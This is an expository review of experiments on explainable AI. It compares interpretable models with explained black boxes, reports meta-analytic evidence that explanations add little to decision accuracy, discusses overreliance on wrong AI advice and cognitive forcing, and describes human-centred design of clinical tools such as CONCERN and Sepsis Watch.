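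Researchers have long disagreed about whether weights or rules are easier to use. *Rules or Weights* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the two in 27,600 trials with 340 people. A neural network classified wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible, using six facts about each. The weights came from a logistic regression and the rules from a decision tree, both of them surrogates, or simpler models trained to imitate the network. The researchers picked cases so that each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time.

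Participants first predicted the network's answer and got feedback after each case. On some trials they could see the weights or rules, and on others they had to remember them. Guessing would have been right half the time.

People were right about 79% of the time on mushrooms and 75% on wine when they could see the rules, but only 64% on both when they couldn't. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as when they could see them. On mushrooms, people were more accurate with visible rules (79%) than with visible weights (66%), possibly because the mushroom data has more nonlinear patterns. On wine, people working from memory did better with weights than with rules.

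In the harder counterfactual task, people had to change one fact as little as possible to flip the network's answer. On wine, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules, while on mushrooms there was no significant difference. Using a computer model of people's reasoning, Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated that people just changed whichever fact came to mind in about 43% of these trials with rules.

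The surrogate probably caused some of the failures. A person could correctly move a wine just past a threshold in the tree and still fail because the network's threshold was somewhere else. The simulated reasoners did better when they overshot the threshold, which fits this explanation. If the tree had been the model itself, a small step past the threshold would have been enough. The results are good evidence about how people read weights and rules, but they probably understate how well people could find such changes in a model whose workings they can see.

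Besides the 340 participants, 300 people failed the comprehension questions and did not take part. The percentages therefore describe people who had shown they could read the display.

Even an exact explanation can mislead through what it leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested explanations of decision trees and logistic regressions. The explanations were the models themselves, so any misunderstanding would come from the reader rather than from a poor approximation. It reports that people read too much into what the explanations left unspecified. For instance, an applicant who reads that high debts led to a refusal might conclude that income played no part.

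### Correcting a concept model by hand

Concept bottlenecks let people see the concepts a model uses and correct them. In the original bird and X-ray experiments, a program replaced the wrong concepts with the right ones, and accuracy rose. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked people to make the corrections.

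Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth. They could see the model's diagnosis and its estimates for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change each estimate with a slider. The model's diagnosis was right for about 70% of the photographs.

Seven of the twelve doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes. These generally brought the concepts closer to the correct values, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis, and its accuracy mostly did not improve. The model evidently gave these concepts less importance than the doctors did. Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, but twelve people are far too few to show whether a difference that small is real.

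Doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 82% of photographs where they did not use the sliders and 66% where they did. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that using the sliders brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's accuracy. But doctors would naturally use the sliders when they already thought the model was wrong, which would produce the same pattern.

In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a concept model. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Some people got an accurate model, and others got one that often misread aces and sevens because it had been trained on cards with a different design.

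People who could see the concepts chose better moves than people who saw only the advice, although the statistical evidence was borderline. Letting people correct the concepts added no significant improvement. In games where people made corrections, they agreed with the model more often (87% of the time compared with 77%), and Furby and colleagues warn that some of this trust was misplaced. People often moved a slider to see what would happen and then moved it back, so many of the changes weren't corrections.

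Furby and colleagues describe two earlier studies with better results. In one, people edited the concepts in a system that recommended documents, which made its recommendations 20% to 47% more accurate. These users may have had an advantage over the dermatologists, since people know their own interests better than any model does. In the other, people chose which concepts to delete from a model whose data had shifted since training. Their choices worked much better than random deletion and almost as well as retraining. That task resembles an analyst's search for bad weights more than a doctor's diagnosis of one patient.

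### Visible models against explained black boxes

Few experiments have compared a model that is interpretable by design with a black box that is explained afterward. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) has the most direct comparison. John-Mathews asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. One hundred got no explanation, and another hundred saw the points system that had made the decision. For the other 200, a neural network made the decision, and they saw either Shapley values or two counterfactuals, one for the loan amount and one for its length. The points system and the neural network were about equally accurate.

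Everyone then answered two questions on each of three subjects. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 2.

| What people saw | Which facts had helped or hurt | How to change the request | What other changes would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points system | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Network with Shapley values | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Network with counterfactuals | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

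The points system did best on two of the three subjects. Shapley values were better for identifying what had counted against the applicant, but they did not help people work out what to do about it. People who saw them still felt more able to change their application than people who saw no explanation. Counterfactuals helped people predict the effect of the changes described but made them worse at predicting the effect of any others, perhaps by drawing attention away from the other facts.

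Some of the correct answers went against common sense, which may be why people without an explanation scored so low on how to change the request. For example, an applicant had a better chance by asking for €3,500 than for €1,000. The comparison also favours the points system because the full list of points contained the answers to all six questions, while the Shapley values covered only the applicant's existing facts. But this is arguably an advantage of visible models, since a bank can show applicants the whole points system.

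The experiment used one hypothetical loan refusal, and John-Mathews presents the results as preliminary. The experiment tested how well applicants could predict what the model would do, not whether anyone could catch an error or make a better lending decision.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell an image model's right predictions from its wrong ones. Its 19 small studies, with 950 online workers, compared Grad-CAM heatmaps of an ordinary network with three models that are interpretable by design. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, ProtoPNet is the prototype network of Chen and colleagues, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

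In one task, people saw one prediction about a bird, along with its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species, with the names hidden, and tried to pick the right species. Random guessing would have scored 50% on the first task and 25% on the second. The last column covers photographs that the model had classified correctly.

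| Explanation | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked the right species from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (post-hoc) | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, though they accepted the fewest with ProtoPNet. Grad-CAM did best when people could compare four explanations, but when the model was wrong, Grad-CAM users picked the right species only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. With photographs of everyday objects, people accepted more wrong predictions from BagNet than from Grad-CAM, so models with built-in explanations did not consistently help people catch more errors.

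Prototype networks depend on people agreeing that two patches look alike. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between people's similarity ratings and ProtoTree's. People answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the mismatch was not due to misunderstanding decision trees.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the HIVE tests did not show prototype models as they work. The tests hid the models' similarity scores, divided the prototypes by species, and asked for finely graded ratings, which people give inconsistently. ProtoTree users also saw a much shortened version of the model and made only the last two decisions themselves. Kim and colleagues had shortened it because the full tree, with 511 questions, overwhelmed people in pilot tests. The full model might have scored differently, but few users would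 have finished it.

People valued the explanations even though the explanations had barely helped them spot mistakes. To give them up, people wanted another model to be about 6 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and about 11 points for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. Most accuracy gaps between readable models and black boxes are smaller than that.

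In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal compared several post-hoc methods with a prototype model, but tested only whether people could predict the model's behavior. Only LIME on tabular data clearly helped people predict both the model's outputs and how changing an input would affect them. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that people in that experiment predicted outputs correctly 82% of the time with LIME and 71% without an explanation. The prototype model helped people predict the effect of changes for both tabular and text data, but did not reliably help them predict outputs.

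Developers can also train a black-box model so that post-hoc explanations fit it better. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), people used two networks side by side, one trained this way and one trained normally, with the same kind of explanation for each. They started from the same case with both networks and modified it to complete a task. They needed significantly fewer steps with the specially trained network and found its explanations more useful, although they could not see inside either network.

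## Do explanations attached to AI advice improve decisions?

Few experiments compare readable models with explained black boxes, but dozens test the narrower question of whether adding an explanation to AI advice improves decisions. Researchers give one group the advice alone and another group the advice with an explanation, then count how many decisions each group gets right. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles, most of them about this question. XAI stands for explainable AI.

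In all of these experiments, people chose between fixed options, such as "genuine" or "fake" for a hotel review. Haag left out experiments that asked people to predict the model's output, so the results cover decisions but not simulatability. Haag also left out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice could have affected their later answers.

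### The average effect

Because the tasks differed, Haag measured each effect in standard deviations:

effect = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. An effect expressed in standard deviations is easier to picture as the chance that a random person from one group outscores a random person from the other. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, this chance is Φ(effect / √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An effect of zero gives a 50% chance.

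| Comparison | Effect | Chance that the person with explanations does better |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice or no AI | 0.52 | 64.3% |
| Explained AI advice or AI advice alone | 0.09 | 52.5% |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | 51.4% |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | 53.1% |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 57.8% |

The comparison of explained AI advice with no AI covers 4,589 people, and the comparison with AI advice alone covers 7,706. People clearly do better with explained advice than with no help, but most of that benefit seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 amounts to about one extra correct answer in 200.

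The overall effect of 0.09 may still be too high. Haag rated how likely each study's methods were to distort its results, for instance because the researchers excluded many participants after assigning them to groups, or didn't explain how they assigned them. Studies with weaker methods reported larger benefits. The most reliable studies found an effect of 0.05, which is not statistically significant. Without the studies at high risk of distortion, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and narrowly misses significance.

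The type of explanation made no clear difference. Compared with AI advice alone, feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of attributions differed significantly from zero, but the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance. The counterfactual estimate is especially uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.21).

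An average can hide large differences between settings. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled only nine articles and found a non-significant effect of 0.07. They estimated that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Haag's collection was larger, and after five unusual results were removed, the rest were mostly consistent with a small benefit, averaging 0.10.

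Most of the experiments used post-hoc methods, so the analysis doesn't show how these compare with models that are interpretable by design. A lender can conclude from it that adding feature attributions to a neural network's advice probably won't improve loan officers' decisions much, but not whether a points score would work better.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

A small average effect may result from two larger effects that cancel out. Suppose an AI advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, the officer gets 76 of those 80 right, and 12 of the 20 where the AI is wrong. If explanations make the officer follow the AI more often, the numbers might change to 78 and 10. The officer still gets 88 right in total, but accepts more of the AI's bad advice.

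Overreliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. Many experiments are poor tests of it because the AI in them is much more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists one on fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with explained advice, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The explained advice helped people, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

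Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. For the review tasks, the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90% to discourage people from copying the AI's answers. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

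Some people saw the AI's answer with only a confidence score, such as 63%. Others also saw an explanation, which for reviews meant highlights on the words or phrases that supported the answer. On beer reviews, people who saw only the confidence score were right 89% of the time, more than either the AI or people working alone (82%). Those who also saw highlights for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks.

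On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people with this kind of explanation did 5% better than people with only the confidence score. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on books without help, and they learned the correct answer after every review. Bansal and colleagues think this may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

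The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Doubting the AI only helps if people can then find the right answer themselves. Explanations that highlighted phrases chosen by a human expert also worked no better than those from LIME.

People still liked the expert's version. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score.

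### Clinicians and biased models

Online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no special training. In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

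The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, then three with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such biased model, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used.

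| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' baseline accuracy, without AI, was 73.0%. Heatmaps reduced the harm from biased advice by only about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

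For patients over 80, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To use this clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area had nothing to do with pneumonia, then work out that the model was treating low bone density as a sign of age. A readable model with age as an input would have shown the problem more directly, although the apartment-pricing experiments suggest that people can miss a bad weight even when they can see it.

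The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to let clinicians review the logic of medical AI tools. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether a common kind of explanation makes that review effective, and found that it did not for the biased models they tested.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes a similar result with specialists. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map explaining it. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

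Some medical studies report better decisions with explanations. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, however, clinicians saw only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it would mislead them when the AI is wrong.

### Making people think before they accept advice

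One possible reason for overreliance is that people rarely study each explanation. Instead, they may rely on a general impression of how good the AI is, which the mere presence of an explanation may improve. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to interrupt this habit with cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine that makes people stop and think when making a decision, as hospitals do with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

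In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, showing the carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour for each. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one. Participants could have spotted the omission by comparing the list with the photograph.

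Some people saw the explained advice immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how they did at picking the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
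| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. Even with forcing, people who had the AI did much worse on the questions it got wrong than people who worked without it.

Forcing also did little for overall accuracy, which rose by only 1 point. The 19-point improvement on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong would by itself have added almost 5 points. So people with forcing must have done about 5 points worse on the questions where the AI was right, probably because they sometimes ignored good advice or never asked for it. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and forcing improved only the overriding. Forcing could still suit a hospital where following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

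Only one of the three designs made people answer before they saw the advice, and the designs' results did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore supports interrupting people in some way, but not specifically having them answer first. No group received advice without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations had any effect.

The more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chooses the tool its staff prefer may therefore get the one that encourages the most overreliance. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work found the best answer (the right ingredient and its best replacement) 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

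Bad advice can still mislead people who decide before seeing it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and recorded how their answers changed after AI advice. The researchers had tampered with the data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, people changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.0 of the twelve cars, and corrected a wrong answer on 0.6.

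Half of these people also saw SHAP values, which made little difference. Seeing them correlated at 0.11 with switching to wrong answers and 0.04 with switching to right ones. With 200 people, correlations that small could easily be due to chance.

### Explanations in words

For the law school questions, Bansal and colleagues had no program that could explain the AI's answers, so one of the researchers wrote the explanations by hand. Each was an argument of up to two sentences, written in the same style whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. They tended to make people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Language models can now write such arguments for almost any answer, which makes the result more relevant than it was in 2020.

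A language model can also answer questions about an explanation. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built EMCEE, a system for people who don't understand a feature attribution they have seen for an image. They started from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles text and pictures, and had it generate thousands of conversations about LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. A second program removed answers that seemed false, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. They repeated this process five times.

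Sixty people without AI expertise took part in the experiment. Twenty talked to EMCEE about the explanations, twenty talked to the original LLaVA-1.5, and twenty read material about them. Before and after these sessions, the researchers tested how well people understood the explanations and whether they could use them to pick the best of several image models. The EMCEE group did better than both other groups on both tests and reported more trust in the explanations.

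The results suggest that good answers to people's own questions can help more than extra reading. But choosing between models is closer to what a developer or buyer does than to what a doctor does with one patient, and the experiment did not test whether people could reject a single wrong prediction. More trust is also a mixed result when the explanation may be unfaithful, because a fluent conversation about a misleading saliency map, like those in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, could make the mistake more convincing. The program used to filter out false answers was wrong on about a fifth of its test sentences.

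### How much could an explanation have helped?

When explanations make no difference, people may have failed to use them, or there may have been nothing to gain from them. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) separate these possibilities by calculating how well an ideal user could do. This user knows how likely each outcome is for every kind of case and always makes the choice with the best expected result.

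Researchers first have to specify the possible decisions, the possible outcomes and a payoff for each combination. The payoff can be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an incorrect one, or a lender can count a default as worse than a lost customer. Researchers can then calculate the scores in the invented example below, which uses payoffs of 1 and 0.

| Who decides, and with what | Correct decisions |
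|---|---|
| Ideal user who knows only that 70% of borrowers repay | 70% |
| Ideal user who sees the applicant's full file | 85% |
| Loan officers with the file and AI advice | 80% |
| Loan officers with the file, AI advice and explanations | 81% |

With the file, an ideal user's accuracy would rise from 70% to 85%, a gain of 15 percentage points. If that gain were close to zero, the outcome would depend almost entirely on things outside the file, and testing explanations on this task would be pointless. The officers already get 80% right, so explanations could add at most 5 points. They added 1, a fifth of what was possible. That fraction would be more useful to the lender than the 1 point alone, because it shows that the officers are still missing something in the file.

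Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal user who already has the full file. A program calculates the explanation from the file and the model's prediction, so the explanation can't contain new information about the applicant. An explanation can still improve real people's decisions, but only by directing them to something they would otherwise have missed or misjudged.

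Guo and colleagues applied this test to Bansal's review experiments. They found that, except for one kind of explanation for book reviews, the explanations gave even an ideal user almost no information that people's own decisions hadn't already captured. The measured effects were correspondingly small, between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted this by first running a small trial without explanations. Bansal's results are therefore weaker evidence about tasks where people overlook a lot of useful information.

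People are barely better than chance at detecting fake hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights can't teach anyone how the model works or how to spot a fake, so much of the benefit may have come from people paying more attention or more often following an AI that was more accurate than they were.

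The ideal user's score is an estimate. No two reviews are identical, so researchers have to group similar ones before they can calculate how often each kind is fake, and the score depends on how they group them. A loan officer may also know something that isn't in the file, such as how an applicant explained a missed payment, and so could outscore an ideal user who has only the file. Guo and colleagues handle this by also giving the ideal user the officers' decisions, which should reflect some of what the officers know.

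### Is accuracy the right measure?

Some people, such as refused loan applicants and auditors, don't make the lending decision and want explanations for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Haag acknowledges that the meta-analysis doesn't cover outcomes such as decision time, mental effort and long-term learning.

For professional users, the accuracy of their decisions is still a fair test. Bansal and colleagues point out that better decisions are one of the main reasons people give for explaining AI advice, and that combining a person with an AI makes sense only if the two together do better than either alone. If a hospital introduces heatmaps to help doctors catch the model's errors, whether doctors catch those errors matters much more than whether they enjoy using the heatmaps.

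Explanations may plausibly help people learn, but Haag's analysis provides little evidence on this because it excluded experiments that gave explanations only after people had finished a task. Haag cites research suggesting that counterfactuals can help people explore how something works, even though they did not improve accuracy in classification tasks. Researchers also need to check what people have learned. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, people who predicted a model's output from memory had learned how the model behaved, but not necessarily how to judge wine or mushrooms.

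The most relevant evidence so far on contesting decisions is John-Mathews's experiment with imagined loan refusals. Counterfactuals helped participants work out how to change their request, so they can be useful to an applicant even when they are useless to a loan officer. But the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help people get mistakes corrected, because nobody in it challenged a real decision.

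People's own ratings are a poor substitute for such evidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts an experiment with 118 non-experts among the most reliable. In that experiment, people who saw counterfactual images reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than people who saw two kinds of feature attribution. In John-Mathews's experiment, however, people who saw Shapley values felt more able to change their application but were no better at doing so.

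Explanations might weaken accountability. In the used-car experiment, people who found the AI more transparent were more likely to hold it responsible for the result, and those who held it responsible switched to wrong answers more often. A doctor or loan officer who holds the AI responsible may check its advice less carefully, even though the law still treats the decision as theirs.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Matschak and colleagues asked about transparency and responsibility after people had finished the task, so those who had followed the AI may have blamed it in hindsight. Seeing SHAP values was only weakly correlated (0.10) with how much responsibility people gave the AI. The researchers suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify any change of mind after seeing the AI's explanation, but they did not test either idea.

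## What does designing with the intended users involve, and does it help?

In most experiments where AI advice came with an explanation, researchers chose the explanation and then tested it on people who had no say in it. That may be one reason explanations have improved people's decisions so little on average. Human-centred design instead starts with the people who need the explanation.

Two hospital tools illustrate most of the process. One predicts events such as unplanned hospital stays, and researchers at IBM recorded in detail how they consulted doctors and nurses about it. The other, CONCERN, warns hospital staff that a patient may be getting worse, and researchers have described both its design and its release.

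### Who has to act, and what they ask

Developers first identify who has to act on the model's output, such as a loan officer or a refused applicant. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts people by their goals and knowledge rather than their job titles, because one person can have different needs at different times. For example, a developer who is auditing a model has the same needs as an auditor.

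Developers then ask these people what they want to know. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, turned such questions into a reusable list called a question bank. They first worked out which questions existing explanation methods could answer and sorted them into nine categories. They then interviewed 20 people, mostly designers, who worked on AI products at IBM, and collected 170 questions that users of those products asked or might ask. The nine categories covered 124 of these. Another 22 were too specific to apply to AI products in general, and the remaining 24 led to five new kinds of question.

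The table below gives an invented question about a loan for each category. The last column adapts a guide for product teams from *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021).

| Category | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model judge applicants in general? | Its rules, or a ranking of its inputs |
| Why | Why is this applicant's risk 31%? | A feature attribution, or similar past borrowers |
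| Why not | Why isn't it below 25%? | The facts that kept it above the limit |
| How to be that | What would get her approved? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | How much more could an approved applicant owe? | The range of debts that leaves the decision unchanged |
| What if | What if she had one late payment fewer? | Running the model again |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Error rates and known weaknesses |
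| Data | Whose records did it learn from? | A description of the training data |
| Output | What should I do with this number? | Instructions for use |

A loan officer with a points score could answer the first six questions from the score. With a neural network, the officer would need a post-hoc method to answer most of them. The last three require written documentation whichever model the lender uses, because a list of points doesn't show how often the score is wrong or whose records it was based on.

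For the hospital tool, Liao and colleagues interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. They spent the first half on the work itself, asking how people judged a patient's risk and what they did to prevent emergencies. They then asked people to imagine an AI system that predicted this risk and to say what they would want to ask it, why they wanted to know, and what a good answer would look like.

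The interviews produced 54 questions. One participant asked twelve, which fell into three groups: why a patient was at risk, what she could do about it, and how the algorithm worked and whose data it had learned from. She asked about the algorithm because she wanted to know when to rely more on her own experience, and she thought a short "cheatsheet" would be enough. Knowing her reasons was useful because a team that had recorded only the question might have given her a long explanation of neural networks instead.

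The team then groups similar questions, decides which matter most, and turns people's reasons into requirements, such as "Tell the doctor when the model is less reliable." The team can later check a design against these requirements.

### Fitting the tool to how people work

Developers also need to know how people already make the decision. Hospital nurses watch patients continuously and record their worries throughout the electronic record, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that colleagues rarely look at these comments. Nurses could clip a coloured note to the front of a paper chart, but electronic records had nothing as noticeable. Yet research suggests that a nurse's worry is reason enough to act before the patient's vital signs change.

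Nurses who are worried about a patient change how they document and which words they use, and CONCERN's developers built their model to use these changes to predict whether the patient will deteriorate. The users' way of working therefore shaped the model as well as its display. A doctor can understand that a warning roughly means the nurses seem worried, without knowing how the model processes the records.

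People may want something other than the model explained. Koch and Fortes Rey (2020), in *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI*, give the example of an online shop that recommends a product. The shop could explain which past purchases led to the recommendation, or how the product would work with something the customer already owns. The second explanation may be more useful to the customer, but it reveals little about how the system chose the product.

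A designer of a clinical tool made a similar point in the 2020 interviews, saying that doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The designer's team had asked how a doctor would look for evidence. The answer was that a doctor would find a paper about similar patients and check its findings on the treatment, so the tool presented statements from such papers.

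### From prototype to hospital ward

Once a team has listed the important questions, designers and engineers choose the model and explanations together. Liao and colleagues point out that, early enough in a project, this may lead the team to pick a simpler model. Their hospital project used a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's history as a sequence, so the team could not get answers to its questions directly from the model. After choosing a model and explanations, a team makes a prototype, evaluates it against the requirements, ideally with users, and repeats the process until the gaps are small.

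Clinicians helped to develop Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning tool that gives early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, the developers replaced a continuous risk number with three brightly coloured categories for low, medium and high risk, to reduce the mental effort of reading the display. But two patients with almost equal risks can get different colours if they fall on either side of a boundary, and the colour does not show a nurse why the model assigned it.

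Sepsis Watch partly solves this problem by having rapid-response nurses monitor the tool, assess the patients it flags, and discuss them with emergency doctors. The doctors therefore hear from a colleague who can answer questions, and don't have to interpret the model alone. In interviews, the nurses said they liked the tool's layout. The researchers think this may be partly because clinicians helped design it, but they had no version designed without clinicians to compare it with.

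CONCERN went live on eight pilot units in July 2020 and on 16 more that September, at two hospitals in the American health system Mass General Brigham. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports interviews with clinicians about their trust in such tools generally and in CONCERN.

Teams need to keep checking a system after release because people may change how they work. One designer in the 2020 interviews said users of a system that read clinical notes wanted to know how it extracted information so they could adapt their note-taking. If nurses did the same with CONCERN, the signals it depends on could change.

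Patient outcomes are the most important test of a tool like this. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. The planned outcomes included deaths in hospital, length of stay and cardiac arrests. Even a large benefit wouldn't show how much came from designing with users, because the trial compares the tool with no tool rather than with one that engineers designed on their own.

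### What 330 design principles recommend

Researchers often summarise projects like these as advice for other developers. *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collects this advice from 35 papers published before November 2023, 15 of them about healthcare. It splits the advice into 330 principles and sorts these into 43 types.

The largest group, with 137 principles, covers what to explain and which methods to use. Another 88 describe qualities of a good system or explanation, most often that it should adapt to the user (15 principles), be simple enough for the user and situation (13) and show where its conclusions came from (10). A further 54 cover the human side, such as users' knowledge and biases, and 51 cover the design process. Under nine of those 51, developers should first check whether anyone needs an explanation.

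Only 11 of the 330 principles recommend involving users and other affected people in the design, seven recommend evaluating the result, and two recommend working in repeated rounds. The papers may take these steps for granted, but a developer who followed the most common advice could still choose explanation methods without consulting anyone.

Some principles also conflict. One paper recommends familiar explanations, while another recommends including something surprising to draw the user's attention. An explanation that traces every step may take too long to read in an emergency. Hughes and colleagues expect such trade-offs and say developers need more guidance on which qualities matter in which setting.

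Hughes and colleagues do not count how many of the principles anyone has tested. Of the 35 papers, 19 based their principles at least partly on studies with users, but drawing a principle from a study is different from testing it. Interviews with doctors might show that they want short explanations, for example, but to test whether explanations should be short, a researcher would have to give doctors short and long ones and see which led to better decisions. Many papers also drew on earlier literature, so several of the 330 principles may come from the same finding.

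Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for people who use a model's output at work, such as doctors and bankers, and illustrate their design process with an imagined case. Experiments do not clearly support this recommendation. In Haag's analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, counterfactuals had an average effect close to zero, though the estimate was very uncertain.

### Narratives against highlighted words

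Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied fake product reviews. They designed explanations around people's own reasoning and compared them with a standard method. They first asked ten people to think aloud while judging genuine and fake reviews. Participants tended to trust short, plainly written reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. Long, polished or pushy reviews made them suspicious, as did contradictions.

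The researchers put these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which labelled each review as real or fake and gave at least two or three reasons based on the cues. They then prompted it to turn these reasons into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for shoppers. For comparison, they highlighted the words that had most influenced another fake-review classifier. They found these words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers to the inputs.

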